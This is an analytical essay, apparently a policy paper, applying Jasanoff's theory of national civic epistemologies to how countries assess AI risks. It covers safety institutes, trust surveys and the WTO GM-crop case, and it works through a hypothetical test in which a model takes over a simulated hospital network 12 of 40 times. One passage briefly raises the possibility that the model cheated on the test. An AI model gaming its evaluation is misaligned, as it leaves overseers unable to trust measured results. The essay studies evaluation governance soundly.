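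The countries' results were much less stable. Germany limited infections and deaths well at first, but by April 2021 it was vaccinating people more slowly than the United States. This is consistent with stable national styles, because a country can argue in its usual way and do well one month and badly the next. But the study's first year can't establish that the styles are stable, and Jasanoff and Hilgartner rely on decades of earlier research for that claim.

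Styles can also change, and Jasanoff accepts that Britain's did after BSE. Britain responded first in its old way, with a judge's inquiry, and then in a new way, with a national debate on GM crops. A theory that allows for such shifts needs to explain when a shock will change a style and when it won't. Jasanoff describes the change well but gives no rule that would have predicted it, or that we could use to predict whether the American turn to secrecy will last.

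Division within a country is a harder problem for the idea of national styles. The Verfassungsblog essay cites a Pew Research Center survey from March 2021 in which 82% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to Americans' health. About 82% of both groups called it a major threat to the economy. People could see closed businesses for themselves, but many had to rely on experts to judge the danger to health. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, Jasanoff (2022) says there seems to be no shared base of trusted expertise on the country's most urgent issues.

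She still describes a common American preference for credentialed experts and open contests between interested parties. The two claims can both be true if Americans agree on how to argue about facts but disagree about who won the argument. Politicians from both parties questioned the halt to CAISI's publications, which is a little evidence of this for AI. But if one party stopped regarding open contests as fair, it would be hard to say that the country still had a single civic epistemology.

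Countries may also be the wrong unit of comparison. Jasanoff left open whether styles might differ between social movements or corporations as well as between countries, according to the STEPS Centre's report on her seminar. AI safety specialists may well have their own style. They move between companies, government institutes and international panels, and they tend to trust structured model evaluations. The British and American institutes may resemble each other partly because they hire from this group.

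### Is it just a name for institutions?

The explanation is circular if we infer Germany's style from its committees and then use that style to explain them. Political scientists can already say, without appealing to national styles, that Germany negotiates with organised interests and that American law gives opponents many chances to sue.

Jasanoff's answer relies on co-production, her term for the idea that a society's knowledge and institutions develop together. In her 2022 essay, she argues that people accept courts and expert agencies largely because these can identify what matters to the public and provide credible knowledge about it. On this view, a national style is part of how an institution works, not a separate cause of it. I think this is a reasonable description of how institutions gain authority, but it makes styles much less able to explain why institutions differ between countries.

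The copied institutes offer a way to test the theory. If only formal design matters, people in different countries should respond to similar institutes in similar ways. If national styles matter too, Germans should object to a design that Britons accept, and their objections should be about who has a seat. So far the evidence on people's responses comes mainly from politicians, lobby groups and specialists, and it is too little to settle the question.

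### Japan and India

Jasanoff's tables don't cover Japan or India, so these cases can't confirm her predictions, but they can show whether the rival explanations hold outside the countries in her tables.

Japan's case supports the explanation that countries copied one another's designs. Its institute opened in February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs, with much the same technical mandate and lack of regulatory power. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Information-technology Promotion Agency hosts the institute, which works on evaluations, research into possible standards and international coordination. Iyer (2024) notes in *From Safety to Innovation* that the American agency NIST's framework for managing AI risks also influenced Japan's AI guidelines. These features can be explained without a distinctively Japanese way of testing expert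 claims, although one might appear in how the institute reaches its conclusions or how the public receives them.

India was still consulting on an institute in October 2024. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced one that would serve as a hub for universities and other partners. This design resembles the network of research institutions that India set up to make its own climate assessments, and the resemblance is the best sign of a lasting national habit in either country. But China also chose a network, and linking existing institutions is cheaper than building a laboratory, so India may have chosen its design more for convenience than because of any shared idea of good evidence.

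### Whom the public trusts

Surveys could provide the evidence on public expectations that institutional records lack. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) comes closest to doing so. Pew surveyed about 3,600 adults in the United States and 28,000 in 24 other countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and India but not China. It asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In India, 89% trusted their own country to do so. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

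The American split is consistent with Jasanoff's view that accountability there starts from distrust, but it could equally reflect what people thought of the government at the time. The question is also about regulation by a whole country, so someone who trusts Germany to regulate AI might still disbelieve a German laboratory's test result. Jasanoff and Hilgartner are wary of survey-based measures and argue that research on trust should begin with a country's political system.

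A more direct test would be to give people in each country the same finding about an AI model and vary who announces it and how. If Jasanoff is right, the most persuasive messenger should differ between the United States, Britain and Germany in the ways the table predicts.

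## Whether one assessment format can be legitimate everywhere

No single format for an international report on AI risk is likely to win public trust in the United States, Britain, Germany, the wider EU and China alike. But these places could still share much of the work by relying on the same measurements of what a model did, while each country's institutions decided what the measurements meant. Jasanoff's idea of epistemic subsidiarity, though she didn't develop it for AI, helps show where the line between shared measurement and national interpretation might lie.

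### The case for national ways of reasoning

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest workable level of government should make a decision, so that a distant authority doesn't override things a community cares about, such as religion or family life. Jasanoff applies it to how governments reason as well as to what they decide. Most citizens can't check a technical decision, so each country has worked out over time how far to rely on experts and how to hold them to account. She thinks these arrangements deserve the same kind of respect as a country's voting system. An international body needs a good reason to replace them, and she rejects the usual one, that risk assessment is purely scientific.

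She allows some local preferences to be overridden. American public schools can't teach creationism, and governments can require schoolchildren to be vaccinated, because modern societies accept science as a reason to override even religious claims. Her principle protects only "legitimate" national preferences, but she gives no test for which ones qualify, which is a serious gap when a government suppresses criticism.

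### Coexistence, cosmopolitanism and constitutionalism

Jasanoff describes three models for putting the principle into practice. In one, coexistence, countries keep their own arrangements and owe each other little beyond preventing spillovers. The EU, for example, lets farmers grow approved GM crops alongside conventional and organic ones, and each member state strikes its own balance between them. The model's weakness is that spillovers are hard to prevent. Honey bees collect pollen from both GM and ordinary fields, so organic honey producers couldn't guarantee that their bees had fed only on non-GM pollen. Beekeepers became a political group that challenged the whole arrangement. AI models cross borders even more easily than pollen does. If Germany restricts a downloadable model and another country doesn't, someone in Germany can have a copy within hours.

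Cosmopolitanism, or mutual recognition, is more demanding, because each country must try to understand why another reached its decision and accept the result unless it threatens its own legitimate aims. Jasanoff thinks unequal power gets in the way, and cites the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in India. The plant stored large amounts of an extremely dangerous chemical. Americans had tolerated this in a thinly populated valley in West Virginia, but Bhopal was a crowded city. The victims' lawyers sued in the United States, where they hoped for higher damages, but an American judge sent the case back to India. Indian lawyers developed new theories of a multinational's liability, but these never became part of American law.

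Bhopal is a less clear example than Jasanoff suggests. The judge rejected the argument by the victims' lawyers that India's legal system wasn't mature enough for such a large case. This was a kind of recognition of India's institutions, but it was also convenient for the United States because it spared an American company a trial at home.

Constitutionalism puts national differences under a common set of higher rules. Governments would first have to spell out principles they have mostly left unwritten, such as when officials may defer to experts. Courts sometimes reveal these principles in passing, as the US Supreme Court did in *Daubert* (1993), when it needed a theory of how science works to set a rule for admitting scientific evidence. Jasanoff calls constitutionalism "an elusive goal" as long as governments give so little thought to the place of science. The EU's AI Act is the nearest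 equivalent for AI, but it relies on member states that had already agreed to obey common courts, and the United States and China share no such court.

### The brief that the trade panel set aside

In *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004), Jasanoff and four other scholars tried to bring the cosmopolitan model into the World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over Europe's delays in approving GM crops. As outsiders to the case, they advised the panel to ask how certain the science was and how far people agreed on the methods and on what needed protection. They argued that certainty and agreement were both high in an earlier case about asbestos but low for GM crops, so public deliberation was a proper part of assessing the crops. What looked like "delay" in one country might therefore be "bona fide prudence" in another. They concluded that the panel should check whether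 European officials had reasoned openly and considered the evidence, and should not redo their science.

The WTO panel accepted the brief into the record but "did not find it necessary" to take it into account. According to WTO (2006), the panel found undue delay for 24 of 27 products. It also ruled against bans by individual member states because they were not based on proper risk assessments.

Jasanoff writes that the scholars never expected to win, and blames a decision-making culture with too narrow an idea of risk. A simpler explanation is that European institutions disagreed with each other, which made it hard for the panel to defer to Europe's way of reasoning. The EU's scientific committees had already cleared products that some member states went on to ban, and the United States and its allies told the panel that they weren't challenging those committees. Howse and Horn, in *European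 Communities*, point out that to win, the EU's trade lawyers would have had to convince the panel that their own colleagues in the Commission had judged the science badly.

The panel's review was largely procedural. The American Society of International Law's summary, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, notes that the ruling mainly concerned narrow issues such as delay and did not decide whether GM crops were safe. The EU still lost, so limiting a review to procedure doesn't necessarily protect a slow national process.

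The WTO later moved closer to what the scholars wanted. *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008) argues that the WTO's appeal judges, ruling that year in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, expected panels to defer more to national assessments. The EU's interpretation, as reported by WTO (2008), was that panels should ask whether an assessment has "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" behind it and need not identify the best science. The EU had an interest in that reading, but the standard would suit AI well because it allows different conclusions without accepting every justification.

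### Would a German commission travel?

International bodies usually seek credibility by keeping their experts away from politics. Jasanoff suggests that procedures like the German inquiry commission, in which politicians and experts write a report together, "may hold more promise". She argues that Germany's joint position on climate change withstood challenge better than the purely expert findings in America and Britain. But she warns that this model grew out of German history, including two world wars from which the country learned the danger of excluding dissent.

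An international version would have no parliament to appoint it. German parties get seats on a commission because people voted for them, but governments would probably choose the politicians for an international one, and they could leave out opposition parties and Chinese critics of the state. Requiring every country to accept a German procedure would also be hard to reconcile with Jasanoff's own principle.

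She could reply that she is recommending inclusion, not the German rulebook. Inclusion is easier for other countries to adopt. An AI testing body could involve critics, users and people at risk when it designs a test, before anyone knows which side the result will help.

### Twelve successes in forty trials

Suppose a government institute lets a new model try 40 times to take over a simulated hospital network, and the model succeeds 12 times, or 30% of the time. This hypothetical test resembles real ones. With so few trials, the observed rate could be far from the model's true rate by chance.

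A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit a small sample. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of trials, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 12 successes in 40 trials, the formula gives 31.8% plus or minus 13.7 points, or about 18% to 45%. If the institute ran 400 trials and got the same 30% success rate, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%.

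The count of 12 is a measurement, and the interval is calculated from it by assuming that every attempt had the same chance of success and that no attempt affected another. More trials would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they wouldn't settle three judgements that the testers and their governments have to make.

**Choosing the task.** Someone has to decide whether this simulated network fairly represents real hospitals. A network modelled on a well-funded German hospital may reveal little about a rural Indian one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks may vary between countries because their infrastructure, institutions and use of AI differ. The testers also have to define success. A model that copies patient records but never controls the equipment might be scored as failing the task, even though the same theft would do serious harm in a real hospital.

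The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a second team gives the same model better tools and more time, and the model succeeds in 24 of 40 trials. The interval is now about 45% to 74%, which barely overlaps with the first team's. Neither team has made a mistake, because the first measured what a hurried attacker might achieve and the second measured what a patient one might. A government choosing between the two figures needs a view about who attacks hospitals and how hard they would try.

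Suppose a country restricts any model with a success rate above 20%. The best estimate is 30%, but 20% is still inside the first team's interval. Officials must decide whether to act on the best estimate or wait until they are more confident that the true rate exceeds the limit. They must also decide whether the limit should apply to the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance, an attacker who makes five will succeed at least once about 83% of the time. This calculation can inform the limit, but it can't determine how much danger to hospitals is acceptable.

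### What each public would ask

Jasanoff's theory predicts that this finding would raise different questions in the United States, Britain and Germany. The entries for the EU and China are guesses based on how their institutions work.

| Place | Likely question | What might answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Can a rival laboratory check this, and who gains from it? | A published method and an open challenge by other experts |
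| Britain | Who ran the test, and can we trust them? | Named testers with a good public record, and a demonstration |
| Germany | Why this hospital and this limit, and who was consulted? | A reasoned report from a group that includes hospitals, staff and patients |
| EU | Did the institute have the legal authority, and did the developer get a hearing? | A mandate, written reasons and a route to court |
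| China | Did a recognised institution use an official standard? | A state-backed test, though this may satisfy officials more than the public |

An institute could give most of these answers about the same 40 trials. It can publish its method, name its staff and explain its choice of hospital without running a different test for each country. But some of the demands conflict. Publishing every detail for American critics might help attackers, and a German consultation might not finish before the model is taken off the market.

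### Accepted by whom?

Governments, experts and publics can each accept a finding that the others reject. A government accepts a finding by endorsing a report or using the result in a decision, though it may endorse a report for diplomatic reasons and then ignore it. Experts accept a finding when they think the method is sound, ideally after someone has repeated the test. Public acceptance is the hardest to observe, but surveys help, as does checking whether people follow advice based on the finding.

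Acceptance by experts doesn't amount to acceptance worldwide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the views of 272 specialists in AI risk. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia and two from Africa. Two people are too few to show whether African experts agree with the rest.

Specialists may also agree partly because they know each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI safety community was close-knit and relied heavily on trust and reputation. They saw a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which people with similar assumptions miss the same errors. If ten members of such a group endorse the result of the hospital test, an outsider shouldn't count that as ten independent checks, although the group can still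 be right.

### Four formats compared

The formats differ in how they would handle the 12 successes and in whose acceptance they are best placed to win.

| Format | What would happen to the finding | Most likely to accept it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single expert report | Writers cite the result and explain its limits | Experts | Outsiders must trust the writers |
| Report approved by governments | Delegates negotiate how to describe it | Governments | Slow, and the wording may become vague |
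| Shared technical core with national reviews | Institutes agree on the measurement, and each country judges what it means | Experts, and perhaps several publics | Costly, and countries may reach different verdicts |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Other governments accept one institute's result without repeating it | Governments and developers | An error or bias spreads to everyone |

A single expert report, like the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's, would deal with the finding fastest. Its writers could compare the two teams' results and explain why they differ. But an American company that disputed the test would have no right to cross-examine anyone, and German hospital staff would have no representative in the process.

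If governments had to approve the text, as they do at the IPCC, they would have more reason to stand by it later. Delegates could hardly change a reported 12 successes to 10, but they could argue for days about whether to call the model "dangerous". The developer's home country would have reason to prefer a milder word. The agreed wording might be too general for a hospital to use.

Mutual recognition would save the most work, and it is easiest if governments recognise only the count and set their own limits. Even then, they need to agree on when two versions are the same model. Jasanoff points out that officials create this kind of equivalence rather than find it in nature. For example, regulators can treat all asbestos fibres as one substance or separate them by type. Testers would similarly have to decide whether a result still applies after a developer adds a safeguard or a user retrains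 the model. Countries with large laboratories would also have more power, because they would produce most of the results and the others would mostly accept them.

A shared technical core fits this example best. Institutes from several countries would design the hospital test together, run it in more than one laboratory and publish results for several levels of effort. National bodies would then take over. American critics could challenge the method at a hearing, British testers could demonstrate the attack to ministers, and a German commission could discuss the limit with hospitals and unions. The EU's scientific panel could advise the AI Office, and China's standards committee could decide whether to write the test into its rules.

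Such a core could easily bring back the linear model. To prevent this, national reviewers need a way to send objections back to the institutes. If Indian reviewers find that the simulated hospital looks nothing like Indian hospitals, the institutes should add another network to the test. Countries without a laboratory would also need money or a regional partner. Otherwise they would only be reviewing other people's choices.

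The proposal is untested. Existing joint tests between institutes cover part of the technical work, but no country has added a national review of this kind. The proposal also leaves the honey bee problem unsolved, because one country's restrictions can't stop a downloadable model from spreading.

### Facts don't vary by country

The model took over the network 12 times, and that count doesn't depend on the observers' nationality. Critics can raise this as an objection to epistemic subsidiarity, but epistemic subsidiarity doesn't require anyone to deny it. A national reviewer may question the choice of hospital, the effort or the limit, but can change the count only with evidence that the testers miscounted or that the model cheated.

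Some national ways of testing claims may be worse than others at finding the truth. Britain's reliance on trusted insiders, for example, failed badly over BSE. One reason to protect national styles anyway is that every style has its own blind spots, and a shared test gives outsiders a chance to catch the mistakes. But protection should have limits. If a national body repeatedly gets checkable results wrong, other countries have good reason to stop relying on it, however well its procedures suit the local public.

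### Censorship and delay

A government could hide the hospital result and call secrecy its national style. Jasanoff's principle offers no clear grounds to reject that defence. A reasonable minimum would be that people can criticise the finding and the body that produced it without punishment, and that the government publishes its reasons.

China's handling of political speech would fail this test. Other countries would then owe less deference to China's official judgements, but they could still use a Chinese laboratory's measurements if they could repeat them. The same minimum would count against the American government's unpublished framework, although Americans can criticise it freely. The minimum is a democratic standard, and a Chinese official could fairly say that it isn't neutral, but without some such standard the principle would protect whoever holds power.

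Delay is harder to judge because careful deliberation and stalling can look the same from outside. Its effect also depends on whether a product needs approval before release. GM crops needed approval before sale in the EU, so a slow decision kept them off the market, but outside China developers can generally release an AI model without prior approval, so a slow review leaves the model in use. A government that wants more time should therefore say what evidence it is waiting for, when it will decide and whether the model stays available in the meantime.

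### When a risk needs one voice

If criminals started using the model against real hospitals, one clear warning would be better than five national reviews with five different messages. After the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, some commentators proposed "minilateralism", in which a few powerful, like-minded states act without waiting for everyone else. Jasanoff objects that this is as narrow-minded in politics as relying on scientists alone is in science. In an emergency, though, only a few states may have access to the model and the skill to test it.

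A warning can settle less than an assessment does. A small group of institutes could announce within days that the model can break into a certain kind of network, and tell hospitals which weaknesses to fix. Hospitals can fix them before their governments agree on whether 30% is too high. The group would have no authority to set a limit for other countries.

A joint warning is risky because, if it is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake at once. The institutes should therefore publish the count and the test conditions with the warning, leaving out details that would help attackers, and give a second laboratory access as soon as possible. If that laboratory can't reproduce the attack, the institutes should correct the warning as publicly as they issued it.
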